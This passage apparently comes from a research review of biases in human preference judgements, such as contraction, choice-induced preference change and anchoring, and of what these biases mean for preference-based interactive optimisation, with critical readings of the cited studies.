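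People comparing two items side by side can still favour the one on the left or the right. Mattos and Ramos looked for this bias in data from a 2020 study by Iwasa and colleagues, in which people chose the moister-looking of two images. Each participant saw every pair twice, with the sides swapped. The estimated order effect was −0.001 on the Bradley–Terry model's log scale, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.056. Even at the upper end of that interval, people would split about 51 to 49 between two equally moist-looking images.

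Mattos and Ramos conclude that swapping the sides effectively controlled for order effects. A simpler reading is that these people did not prefer either side, because swapping only balances such a preference and the model should still have detected it.

An average near zero can also hide biases that differ between pairs. In the 2014 experiment in which the other tone could be higher or lower, participants chose the first tone almost exactly half the time (49.2%). Contraction still made them noticeably less accurate when the repeated tone came second, but the errors went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. The moisture study therefore gives good evidence against a uniform preference for one side, but no evidence about the effect of earlier pairs, which its model did not include. Moisture is also closer to a fact about an image than to a matter of taste.

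### Preferences between items met in turn

*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (Dery, 2022) comes closer to the artist's situation. Students at Ariel University in Israel watched 8 to 12 of their classmates' project presentations per session and graded each one, from "Outstanding" to "Needs improvement", right after it ended. If a student gave a project the same grade as an earlier one, an app asked which of the two was better. The student then had to compare a presentation that had just ended with one from minutes or perhaps an hour before.

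The analysis covered 244 students in ten sessions. For each grade, Dery counted how often a student ranked the tied projects exactly in order of presentation, with the first as the best, and how often in exactly the reverse order.

| Grade | Earliest project ranked best, and so on | Latest project ranked best, and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 19% | 16% |
| Very good | 17% | 10% |
| Good | 19% | 30% |
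| Fair | 32% | 42% |
| Needs improvement | 14% | 43% |

Neither column differed significantly from what random orders would produce, and Dery reports no bias towards the first or the last projects. The test is weak because it treats each column as five observations, regardless of how many rankings each percentage is based on. Students gave few low grades, so the large gap in the last row may come from only a few cases.

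The small differences also run opposite to what contraction predicts. Contraction should make a remembered outstanding project seem worse, which favours later projects, and a remembered poor project seem better, which favours earlier ones. But the comparisons include only projects with equal grades, so if the memory of an excellent early project changed the grade of a later one, the app might never have presented that pair. Everyone in a session also saw the presentations in the same order, so a run of strong projects late in the day could look like a bias.

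Satake, Nagano and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli*, studied how pleasant people find the touch of focused ultrasound, which can press lightly on the skin from a distance. A moving focus feels like a stroke along the arm. Ten people rated 15 such strokes from −3 to 3. Each person then chose the more pleasant stroke in 45 to 66 comparisons. These included every pair with equal ratings twice and every pair one point apart once.

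Satake and colleagues claim that this method is less sensitive to the effects of earlier strokes. For example, when similar strokes follow one another, boredom may make each feel less pleasant than the last. Comparison would cancel most of that effect, but it would not cancel contraction, which could affect a stroke that has already ended.

We cannot answer this question from the scores before and after the comparisons. The two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.8 for every participant, and most participants' scores moved by an average of 0.5 to 1 point. But Satake and colleagues calculated the later scores from the participants' choices with the Bradley–Terry model instead of collecting new ratings, and they filled in an average of 64 of the 105 possible pairs from the original ratings. This made a high correlation likely, and any effect of earlier strokes on the original ratings carried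 over into the later scores.

The comparisons sometimes reversed the order of two strokes. Satake and colleagues suggest that the participant could judge more clearly when comparing. Random error or a bias in the memory of the first stroke could also have produced these reversals.

### From tones to taste

We have reason to expect contraction in preferences, because experimenters have found it in sight, hearing and touch, and the Bayesian account applies to any quantity that a person remembers imperfectly, which could include how much they liked something. Contraction matters most for close pairs, such as those at the end of a search.

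The bias may be smaller when people judge by taste than in the two-tone task. A listener who hears 160 bare tones, each a twentieth of a second long, has little to distinguish them by. The artist can remember that a surface was blue and slightly scratched, or that it was the best so far. Such details should protect the memory, which would make *w* smaller for surfaces than for tones. The two-tone figures are therefore evidence that comparisons can depend heavily on earlier items, but not an estimate of how heavily judgements of taste depend on them.

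Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. In the experiments on faces, an attractive face made the next one look plainer, by about 0.23 points for each point of attractiveness. Suppose the artist sees a surface worth 8 and then one worth 8.5, after a run with an average of 5. If contrast works the same way for surfaces, the second one looks like a 7.8 and loses. If there is only contraction, with a *w* of 0.3, the artist remembers the first as a 7.1, and the second wins by more than it should. When both biases are present, the outcome depends on which is stronger.

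An experiment could measure the combined effect without knowing anyone's true preferences. Researchers would ask many people to choose between the same two surfaces, after showing a random half of them a splendid pair and the other half a dull one. Any difference between the two groups' choices beyond random variation would then come from the earlier pair. To measure how much of the effect depends on memory, researchers would need to run one version with the two surfaces side by side and another with one shown after the other. None of the studies of pitch, length, loudness, moisture, student projects or ultrasound did this for preferences. However, votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, allow a related test.

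## Whether choosing an option changes how much it is liked

Contraction bias distorts the artist's memory of a surface. Choosing a surface by clicking on it might also change how much the artist likes it. If so, each comparison would alter the preference that the next one is supposed to measure.

### The free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. The chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell. Many researchers have since repeated this *free-choice experiment* with the same result. They add the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall and call the total the *spread*.

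The best-known explanation is Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. An artist who has picked one of two surfaces feels uneasy about its faults and the other's strengths, and relieves the unease by liking the chosen surface more and the rejected one less. Bem proposed instead that people work out what they like partly by noticing what they choose.

Both explanations assume that liking changes. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that ratings of the chosen and rejected items can move apart even when liking stays the same, because ratings are noisy and a choice reveals which item the person already liked more.

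Suppose the artist's true liking stays at 7 for surface A and 5 for surface B. Each rating is one point too high or too low, with equal chance. A quarter of the time, both surfaces get a 6, and the experimenter pairs them because the artist seems to like them equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the artist then chooses A 88% of the time. In the second round of ratings, A gets 7 on average and B gets 5. If the artist chose A, the chosen surface's average rating has risen by one point and the rejected one's has fallen by one, a spread of 2. If the artist chose B, the spread is −2. The average spread is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2, or about 1.5 points, even though the artist's liking for both surfaces hasn't changed.

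Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found that ratings of chosen and rejected items spread apart after a choice even in simulated participants whose preferences were fixed. This false spread was clear when the two items had received the same initial rating and barely noticeable when one had been rated much higher, because an easy choice adds little information to the ratings. Dissonance theory also predicts a larger spread after difficult choices, so this pattern cannot show whether preferences really changed.

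The problem also affects experiments that measure preferences only through choices. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. The children picked the rejected sticker 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had received the first sticker without choosing it. This difference need not mean that rejecting a sticker made it less attractive, because children with fixed preferences who always chose the sticker they liked more would also pick the rejected one only about a third of the time. If A is the chosen sticker, B the rejected one and C the third, three of the six possible orders of preference put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. In two of these three, C is also above B.

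Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences produce a positive spread under three mild assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, disproved the theorem with a counterexample in which the spread can be negative. They still reject the original experiment because a valid test should show no change when preferences have not changed.

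### Separating the choice from the liking

The example with surfaces A and B suggests two better designs. In the first, the artist rates both surfaces twice and only then chooses. The spread is still 1.5 points, but the choice cannot have caused it. People who rate and choose in this order can serve as a control for people who choose after the first rating and before the second. In the second design, a coin decides which surface counts as chosen, so the false spread would average zero.

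Chen and Risen used the first design in two experiments at the University of Chicago. Students ranked 15 art prints by preference, chose between the prints they had placed 7th and 9th, and ranked all 15 again. A control group made this choice only after the second ranking. The table gives the average spread, measured in ranking places.

| Experiment | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
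|---|---|---|
| 80 students, who would receive one of twelve chosen posters | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 students, who would receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing cannot have caused the spread in the control group, which is four fifths as large as the other group's spread in the first experiment and about half as large in the second. The difference between the groups could easily be chance in the first experiment and is borderline in the second (p = 0.06). A traditional analysis would have given a significant effect even in the first (p = 0.046), because it excludes people who choose their lower-ranked item but cannot exclude their counterparts in the control group.

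Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that corrected for the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies had found 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign of publication bias. So choosing seems to change how people evaluate items, though less than psychologists believed before 2010.

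Chen and Risen's second experiment gives an idea of what 0.40 means for a comparison. The difference between its groups was about 0.38 standard deviations, or one place in the ranking. Across both experiments, 134 of the 180 students (74%) chose the print they had ranked two places higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a difference in utility of about 1.07, or roughly 0.5 per place. An effect of typical size would then turn an even choice between two prints into one of about 62 to 38. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it relies on a borderline result from one experiment.

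### Blind, false and predetermined choices

In the second kind of design, the choice carries no information about what the person likes. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told 21 people that two holiday destinations would flash on the screen too briefly for them to notice, but the screen showed only strings of symbols. Participants pressed a key for the left or the right option, and the computer then revealed which destination they had supposedly chosen. They later rated these destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice, and neither set of ratings changed.

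This result is fragile. Ratings of the chosen destinations rose significantly, but the difference between that change and the change for rejected destinations was not significant at the usual level. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people, about twice as many as in this study, made a similar blind choice between landscapes, and their ratings did not change.

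Johansson et al. (2013) misled people about choices they had really made. They asked participants to choose between two faces and sometimes presented the rejected face as the one picked. In a second round with the same pairs, participants chose these faces more often than before, and at the end they also rated them as more attractive. This is the most worrying result for preference-based optimisation, because the effect appears in later comparisons, not only in ratings. A rating might rise only because people want their numbers to agree with a choice they remember, and that motive would not affect a choice between two new surfaces.

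Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, also measured later choices, but with real money and no deception. Participants first made eight choices, each between a target lottery and an alternative. The targets were obviously better than the alternatives for a random half of the participants and obviously worse for the rest, so the researchers could determine in advance whether someone who wanted more money would choose all the targets or reject them all. The 586 participants who chose as expected then chose between each target and a new lottery. Those who had chosen the targets picked them again in 6.05 of the 8 later choices on average, and those who had rejected them picked them in 6.02. In the four harder pairs, the two groups picked the targets 60% and 58% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

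The sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so this is strong evidence against an effect of merely clicking on an option. It is weaker evidence about the artist's situation, because the first choices in this experiment were obvious and dissonance theory predicts a change only after difficult ones. Lotteries also have stated prizes and probabilities, so how much people like them has less room to change than how much they like the look of a metal surface.

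*Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment in which choosing did not change preferences, even when participants were told to compare the two items, as the artist must also do in preference-based optimisation. This is one result against a meta-analysis of 43 studies, but it is a reason not to assume that the average effect applies to every kind of comparison.

### How long the change lasts

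Lee and Holyoak (2023) found that the values people assign to the options move apart while they are still deciding, and that part of this change later fades. If so, the artist's click already reflects the change, and the incumbent starts the next round with only part of its gain.

The evidence on longer periods is contradictory. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments. In one, by Frey and colleagues, the spread in ratings of books stayed constant for half an hour. In the other, Walster found no spread in ratings of jobs immediately after the choice, a reversed spread after 4 minutes, the expected spread after 15 minutes and none after 90. Both findings are hard to interpret because free-choice experiments of that period did not control for what choices reveal about existing preferences. But fixed preferences with constant noise would produce a similar spread at every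 delay, so they do not explain Walster's pattern.

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to rate holiday destinations again two and a half to three years after choosing between them. Destinations picked in a difficult choice still had higher ratings than before the choice. Only 18 of the original 39 participants returned, and only nine of these had made their own choices in the first session. The other nine made theirs about three years later, as a control for existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama object that these late choices may be more or less noisy than the early ones, which would change the size of the false spread. They note that the 2012 paper reports no significant difference between the two groups after the delay.

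*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in Singapore in which people were shown a face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. This made no difference to their ratings two weeks later. An effect could therefore plausibly last for a twenty-round session, but there is no good evidence that it lasts for weeks.

### An incumbent that wins many rounds

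Each destination in the blind-choice experiment appeared in only one pair, but an incumbent in preference-based optimisation may win ten rounds in a row. The experiments described here do not show whether each win adds to its advantage, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of choice-induced change during this kind of optimisation.

How often a better challenger wins depends on whether the incumbent's gain from winning fades, persists or grows. Suppose the challenger is better by 0.5 and the incumbent gains 0.5 from one win. That gain is the upper end of what Chen and Risen's second experiment implies if the whole spread came from the chosen print. If the gain fades before the next round, the challenger wins 62% of the time. If it persists but does not grow, the challenger wins half the time. If a second win adds another 0.5, the gain reaches the full point assumed in the earlier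 incumbent example, and the challenger wins 38% of the time.

The program's records alone are not enough to tell which of these is happening. An incumbent becomes harder to beat even if the artist's taste is fixed, for the same reason that the children rejected the same sticker twice. A lengthening winning streak is therefore not evidence that choosing a surface has made the artist like it more. If the artist never makes a mistake and the challengers are random, an incumbent with one win is the best of two surfaces and beats the next challenger two times out of three. After nine wins it is the best of ten and beats the next challenger ten times out of eleven.

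The artist may also like the incumbent more because it is familiar. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe the *mere exposure effect*, a well-replicated tendency to like things more after simply encountering them. In a free-choice experiment, people see the chosen and rejected items about equally often, so exposure should affect both. In a search, the artist has seen the incumbent in every recent round but has never seen the challenger.

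The fixed utility function in the 2010 tutorial cannot represent either effect, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the same formula. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues criticise the assumption that utility is fixed and object that researchers often treat a reversed choice as noise without examining why the person reversed it.

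Researchers could adapt the lottery experiment to measure this effect. They would pair the same surface with clearly worse ones for a random half of users and with clearly better ones for the rest. Everyone would then compare it with a new surface. Both groups would have seen it equally often, so any difference beyond chance would come from having chosen it.

### Whether the change is an error

Even if such an experiment found that the artist likes a surface more after choosing it, a program should correct for this only if the extra liking is a mistake. The artist's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it is.

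Stuart Armstrong's *Three anchorings*, which comes from research on how machines could learn human preferences, compares three situations in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, the detail is the last two digits of their social security number, as in the research on coherent arbitrariness. In the second, it is whether the seller is rude, and in the third, whether the chocolates taste delicious or disgusting. Someone who records only the details and the prices sees the same pattern in all three.

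Armstrong also makes this argument with a simple model. A buyer pays £3 for a chocolate bar after seeing a wheel of fortune stop at £100, and £1 after seeing it stop at a penny. The same buyer pays £3 for a bar with nuts and £1 for one without. In the model, one part of the buyer's mind selects the relevant facts and another part turns them into a price. The first part selects whether the bar has nuts but not the number on the wheel, yet the number still affects the price. It then seems natural to call the number's effect a bias and the effect of the nuts a matter of taste.

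But a second buyer could pay the same prices while treating the number as relevant and the nuts as irrelevant. For this buyer, the number's influence would reflect a preference and the nuts' influence would be a bias. Purchase records could not distinguish the two buyers. Even someone who could look inside their minds would have to assume that an influence is an error if the person does not treat it as relevant. Observation alone cannot establish this assumption, because it concerns what ought to count.

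However, Armstrong himself points out that nobody argues that people really value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard. He expects similar agreement that the taste of the chocolates is a genuine reason to pay more, and disagreement about the rude seller. He has not run a survey, but the claim about the number is hard to dispute. This agreement does not refute his argument, because it comes from people's beliefs about each other's minds, not from the prices. He hopes such shared beliefs can supply the missing assumption.

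They settle the case of the random number, but not every case of choice-induced change. If the artist likes a surface more because of a blind key press, the cause is as arbitrary as a wheel of fortune, and most people would probably call the result a bias. But most would say the artist had learned something if comparing two surfaces made the artist notice how well the scratches catch the light. Sharot and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the extra liking is useful because it helps people commit to a decision and stop dwelling on the alternatives. An artist might welcome that even if the initial choice was random.

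All three could raise the incumbent's utility by the same amount and lead to the same clicks. To decide what to correct, the program's designers would have to know why the artist came to like the incumbent more and whether the artist accepts that as a good reason.

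## Studies of people using interactive elicitation and optimisation

In an interactive procedure, each answer helps determine the next question, so a small early bias can grow or fade before the person reaches a result. Two groups of researchers have studied complete procedures. Decision analysts, who interview people to help them make decisions such as which flat to rent, have deliberately varied the starting point. Computer scientists have run optimisation loops with real users, but mostly to measure how fast and pleasant the loops are.

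### Finding the middle of a range of rents

Decision analysts often use multi-attribute value theory, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in 1976. To help someone choose a flat, the analyst scores each flat from 0 to 1 on attributes such as rent and commuting distance, multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, and adds the results. The analyst therefore has to know how much each rent is worth to that person. A rent of €1,100 is halfway between €700 and €1,500 in money, but it may not be halfway in value.

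*Midvalue splitting* is a common way to find the halfway point. The analyst looks for a rent at which the drop from €1,500 to that rent is worth as much to the person as the further drop to €700, and gives that rent a score of 0.5. Splitting each half in the same way gives the rents that score 0.25 and 0.75.

The analyst usually starts by suggesting a rent. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) tested whether this suggestion acts as an anchor. They recruited 440 people online in six European countries and analysed the answers of 320. Most of the other 120 had given identical or out-of-range midvalues, so the procedure is evidently difficult for many people.

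Participants in the high-anchor group considered two drops in rent, from €1,500 to €1,340 and from €1,340 to €700. They chose the drop for which they would accept a larger increase in commuting distance. They then answered the same question with €1,180 in place of €1,340, and finally typed the middle rent that would make the two drops equally valuable. The low-anchor group did the same with middle rents of €860 and then €1,020.

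Sun and colleagues also tested two remedies. One group received no suggested rent. Two other groups received *counter-anchors*, one low and one high, in either order. The table gives the average midvalues as positions in the range, where 0 is the lowest rent or shortest distance and 1 is the highest rent or longest distance. The last column concerns a check with three flats.

| Rents suggested | Midvalue for rent | Midvalue for distance | Third flat scored above the other two |
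|---|---|---|---|
| €860, then €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 37 of 73 people |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 37 of 60 |
| €860, then €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 36 of 58 |
| €1,340, then €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 42 of 61 |
| €1,340, then €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 56 of 68 |

The high anchors led to higher midvalues than the low ones, by 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for distance. For someone who used the full range of rents, the rent effect corresponds to a midvalue of about €1,092 with the high anchors and €1,036 with the low ones. The last rents suggested to the two groups were €160 apart, so roughly a third of that gap carried over into the answers.

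People who saw no suggestion answered almost like the low-anchor group, so nearly all of the difference came from the high anchors. One likely reason is that the low anchor of €1,020, at 0.40 in the range, is close to what people said unprompted, while the high anchor of €1,180, at 0.60, is well above it. The evidence for counter-anchoring is mixed. For rent, both orders gave results between those of the low and high groups, but for distance they gave results no higher than the low anchors did.

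The check in the last column shows how an anchor can change a recommendation. Before splitting any range, participants adjusted the third flat until they liked it exactly as much as two others. Given the ranges and weights, those two flats scored 0.5 whatever the person's midvalues were, so the third should also have scored 0.5. It scored higher than the other two for 82% of participants after high anchors, compared with 51% after low anchors. An analyst who trusted the scores would have recommended the third flat to many people who had just judged all three equally good.

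This check also complicates the case for the remedies. The third flat's average score was significantly above 0.5 in every group. The low-anchor group came closest to 0.5, averaging 0.52, while the group without anchors averaged 0.54. Sun and colleagues judge a remedy by whether its results fall between those of the two anchored groups, but judged by the third flat's score, the "biased" low-anchor group was the most consistent with its earlier answers.

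People saw the anchors in questions they answered by choosing, but they gave the midvalue itself as a number. In practice, an analyst would keep asking which drop is worth more until the person had no preference, whereas Sun and colleagues stopped after two such questions. Their experiment therefore shows that figures mentioned in a comparison can bias a number given afterwards, but not that they bias the next comparison.

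### Weights and swaps

The weights of the attributes can also depend on how the analyst asks. In the *Tradeoff procedure*, the analyst compares two attributes by finding two flats that the person likes equally. Suppose someone prefers a flat with the lowest rent and longest commute to one with the highest rent and shortest commute. The analyst raises the rent of the first flat until the person likes both equally. If the new rent has a value of 0.6, commute has 0.6 times the weight of rent, so the weights are 0.375 for commute and 0.625 for rent.

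With three or more attributes, the analyst uses one as the reference for all the others, usually the most or the least important. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people give weights in different versions of the procedure. They found that the choice of reference significantly affected the weights, and that using both references together, a method called the best–worst tradeoff, reduced the effect. Each person went through the different versions, so differences in taste between groups cannot explain the result. The result does not independently confirm the study of midvalues, because both sets of data come from one questionnaire.

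Starting points also affect simpler weighting methods. In SMART, people first give the least important attribute a low number and then score the others upwards. In Swing, they start with the most important attribute and score downwards. Sun and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Rezaei, both methods produced weights that were too equal. If people adjusted too little from either starting point, that would explain the result. The study used a task with known correct weights, so unlike the studies of flats, it could show which way the answers were wrong.

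Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, compared SMART and Swing with the best-worst method, in which people compare every attribute with the most important one and with the least important one. The best-worst method produced less equal weights. The likely benefit comes from having two opposite starting points. People using this method also rate how much more one attribute matters than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. The result therefore tells us little about comparisons in which people only click on the option they prefer, though it is sometimes described as a success for pairwise comparison.

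The order of questions can affect the final choice even when nobody suggests a starting value. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment on *even swaps*, in which a person changes one attribute of an option and says how much another would have to change to make up for it. Once all the options are equal on an attribute, the person can ignore that attribute, and the process continues until one option is clearly best. Different orders of swaps systematically led to different final choices, an effect called *path dependence*.

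They trace it to small biases that accumulate from swap to swap, such as loss aversion and *scale compatibility*, the tendency to give extra weight to the attribute one has to answer in. Suppose flat A costs €900 and is 20 km from work, while flat B costs €1,100 and is 8 km away. If each kilometre closer to work is worth €15 to the person, A is better by €20. Now suppose the person gives 20% more weight to whichever attribute they answer in.

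If the analyst shortens A's commute to 8 km and asks what rent would make up for it, the person says €1,050 instead of the correct €1,080, so A looks cheaper than B at the same distance. If the analyst instead raises A's rent to €1,100 and asks for the distance, the person says 8.9 km instead of 6.7 km, and B looks better. This bias arises because even swaps require people to express one attribute in units of another, which they don't have to do when they click on one of two flats.

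### A search by choices that depended on its start

The study closest to preference-based optimisation is Buchanan and Corner (1997), *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*. In it, people looked for the best solution to a production scheduling problem with three conflicting objectives. Some used a method by Zionts and Wallenius, which starts from a given solution and offers directions for improving it. The person chooses the direction they prefer, moves to a new solution and repeats this until none of the directions offered looks like an improvement. Others used free search, exploring the solutions directly.

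The starting solution had a statistically significant effect on the outcome in the Zionts–Wallenius method but not in free search. People using the Zionts–Wallenius method answered by choosing, so this is evidence that a choice-based procedure can still depend on where it starts. It is weaker evidence that free search is better, because the effect may be of similar size in both methods even though it was significant in only one, and the methods differ in more than their starting points.

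The result also does not show that anyone judged a solution differently because of the starting point. Suppose an artist's ideal gloss is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the utility of a surface is minus a quarter of its squared distance from that ideal. The artist changes the gloss one point at a time and stops when the next step would improve the utility by less than 0.5, because such small differences are hard to see. The artist stops at 6 when starting from 2 and at 8 when starting from 10, although each surface has the same utility in both cases.

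The final surfaces differ by two points, although the artist would have judged every pair in the same way in both sessions. The final surface would also depend on the starting point for a computer program with fixed preferences and the same stopping rule. Under anchoring, starting at 2 rather than 10 would change how an artist judges the same pair of surfaces. Buchanan and Corner attribute the effect to anchoring, but fixed preferences combined with a stopping rule could also make the final solution depend on the first one.

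If the search stops too early, offering a wider choice of new options or running a few more rounds should help. But if the starting point has changed how people judge the options, more rounds of the same kind may only confirm the bias.

### Searching for a known target

In their 2010 tutorial, Brochu and colleagues tested a complete optimisation loop with five people. The participants saw a picture of a target material and tried to find it by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. The program chose the images using expected improvement in 50 trials and at random in another 50. Participants needed 8.56 clicks on average with expected improvement and 18.40 with random pairs.

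This is good evidence that the program searches efficiently with human answers, which are less consistent than a simulated user's. But participants judged against a fixed target rather than by their own taste, which could have shifted during the session. Because they could check the target, an anchor was unlikely to change how it looked to them. The study also had no group that gave ratings, so it cannot support the tutorial's claim that comparisons are less prone to anchoring.

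### Six ways of asking

Ou and colleagues ran a much larger study, which they wrote up in 2022 and published in 2026. They repeat the claim that ratings suffer from drift and anchoring, and for anchoring they cite *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, as the tutorial does. Their experiment compares interfaces in a working loop, but no condition varies the early items.

They collected data from 635 people online and analysed 360, after excluding those who answered too quickly or gave inconsistent personal details, among others. Half of the 360 adjusted the colours of three photographs, with five settings such as brightness and contrast. The other half tried to get the shortest summaries of three news articles that still kept the meaning, with a language model that had four settings. For each task, 30 people used each of these interfaces:

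- a slider to rate a single option;
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed;
- a separate slider for each of several options;
- a ranking of several options without ties;
- a ranking with ties;
- a ranking with distances, in which people place options on labelled levels from "Terrible" to "Excellent".

All the interfaces also had an "I don't know" answer. The first four rounds showed options from across the whole range of settings. From the fifth round the optimiser chose the options, and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

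People who rated single options needed more rounds than people who compared pairs, for both photographs and articles. The difference was modest: a randomly chosen single-rating task took more rounds than a randomly chosen pairwise task about 60% of the time. The tests treat each person's three photographs or articles as separate observations, which gives 90 observations per group from only 30 people. If each person's three results tended to be similar, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

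Even if the difference is real, it does not necessarily mean that comparisons measure taste better. By the end of the opening rounds, people comparing pairs had seen eight options and people rating had seen four, so those comparing pairs were more likely to have seen a satisfactory one. The pairwise optimiser also kept showing the best option so far. It is easier to judge an option good enough when it is on the screen than to remember that one from six rounds ago was.

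People chose between two photographs faster than they rated one, even though they had twice as much to look at. This supports one part of the tutorial's argument, that comparing takes less effort. Part of the difference may come from the controls, because clicking a button is quicker than positioning a slider. For the articles, time per round did not clearly differ between the two methods.

### Results that do not agree with each other

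Ou and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100. In the summarisation task, people who compared pairs averaged 63.75, and people who rated single options averaged 57.02. The paper describes this difference as non-significant in the results section but significant in the discussion, and its table gives a p-value below 0.001. The published averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.02 if the 90 tasks in each group are treated as independent, and about 0.19 if each group's 30 people are treated as one observation each. The strength of the evidence is probably somewhere in between. The study found no significant difference for photographs.

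There is a bigger conflict about which interface led to the best results. To compare the interfaces that ask for preferences, Ou and colleagues used the latent utility that each optimiser had estimated from the participants' answers. For summaries, they write that this utility did not rise significantly over the rounds, and that the ranking with distances beat the pairs and both of the other rankings. The figures in their table give a different picture:

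| Measure for text summaries | In the prose | In the table of results |
|---|---|---|
| Change in estimated utility over the rounds | Slight fall, not significant | Significant rise |
| Pairs against ranking with distances | Ranking better | Pairs better by 0.229 (p < 0.001) |
| Other two rankings against ranking with distances | Ranking with distances better | No significant difference |

For photographs, the text and the table both show that the ranking with distances did best, by 0.170 over pairs and by about 0.06 over the other rankings. If the table is correct, pairs did best in one task and the ranking with distances did best in the other. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between these two interfaces in either task, so it does not settle the question.

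Even a corrected table could not show which interface works best, because utilities estimated from different groups' choices are not on the same scale. A higher average may mean that participants liked the results more, or only that the model was fitted to more answers or less noisy ones.

The interfaces also used different optimisers: standard Bayesian optimisation for the two with sliders, a method designed for pairwise choices for the pairs, and an extension of that method for the three rankings. Ou and colleagues tested the optimisers on artificial functions and found that all of them beat random search. This checks the programs, but it does not show that they work equally well with people, who remember earlier options and get tired. The effect of the interface therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the optimiser.

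Participants' ratings also rose over the rounds in both tasks, which Ou and colleagues take as a sign of successful optimisation. The options may well have improved, but ratings would also rise if participants became more generous. The independent measures only partly help to distinguish these explanations. The summaries became shorter, as intended, but according to the table their overlap with a human-written summary did not clearly change.

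### What a ranking with distances brings back

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with distances, and suggest pairwise comparison where quick decisions matter most. They argue mainly that a plain comparison does not connect one round with the next. If A beats B in round three and C beats D in round fifteen, nothing links the two pairs unless the program shows one of the options again. Labels would link them, for example if the artist calls A "good" and C "excellent".

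That link depends on the artist using the labels the same way throughout. If the artist has become stricter by round fifteen, they may rate C only "good" even though it is better than A. The recommended interface therefore brings back the problem that designers introduced comparisons to avoid, although it collects more information per round.

The optimiser shows the best option so far again in later rounds, so the same photograph may receive several labels during a session. A designer could use these repeated labels to detect drift. If the photograph's label falls from "excellent" to "good" while it still beats the same rivals, the artist's scale has probably shifted rather than their preferences.

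Ou and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could look for such cases without running a new study. The photographs would suit this search better than the summaries, because the language model can produce different texts from the same settings. The analysis would measure drift in how participants use labels, but it could not show whether good or bad opening items caused it.

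### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the tutorial's claim that early experiences dominate ratings and that comparisons avoid this. A direct test would start the same optimiser from different early items and collect ratings from some people and comparisons from others. With the artist's surfaces, half of the participants would begin with four rounds of dull surfaces and the other half with four rounds of attractive ones. Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned to rate or compare the surfaces.

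Both arms should use the same screen, showing two surfaces per round. Participants in one arm would rate each surface from 1 to 10, and those in the other would click on the better one. Ou and colleagues list rating two options as a possible interface, but they did not test it. The optimiser should use the same Gaussian process and the same rule for picking new surfaces in both arms, and only the formula that connects utilities with answers should differ.

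The main result should be the settings of the final surface, because a gloss setting of 6 means the same in both arms. Average ratings would not be enough. If starting with dull surfaces raises every later rating by the same amount, it does little harm to the search. It does harm the search if the effect fades. Suppose ratings are one point too high at first and correct by round ten. An early surface that deserves a 6 then gets a 7 and stays ahead of a later one that correctly gets a 6.5.

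Researchers would also have to allow for the fact that the result of any unfinished search depends partly on where it started. A click carries less information than two ratings, so after twenty rounds the comparison arm may still be closer to its opening surfaces, even if nobody's judgement has changed. To estimate the size of this effect, researchers could run simulated users with fixed preferences through the same optimiser from both openings, then check whether real users' results depend more on the opening than the simulated users' results do.

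A second check would be to have everyone judge the same ten pairs of surfaces, selected in advance, after the last round. If people who had started with dull surfaces chose differently from people who had started with handsome ones, then the starting surfaces or the rounds that followed from them would have changed their preferences. If both groups chose alike but had ended up with different surfaces, the search would be the more likely cause of the difference. Repeating the ten pairs a week later would show whether any change in preferences had lasted.

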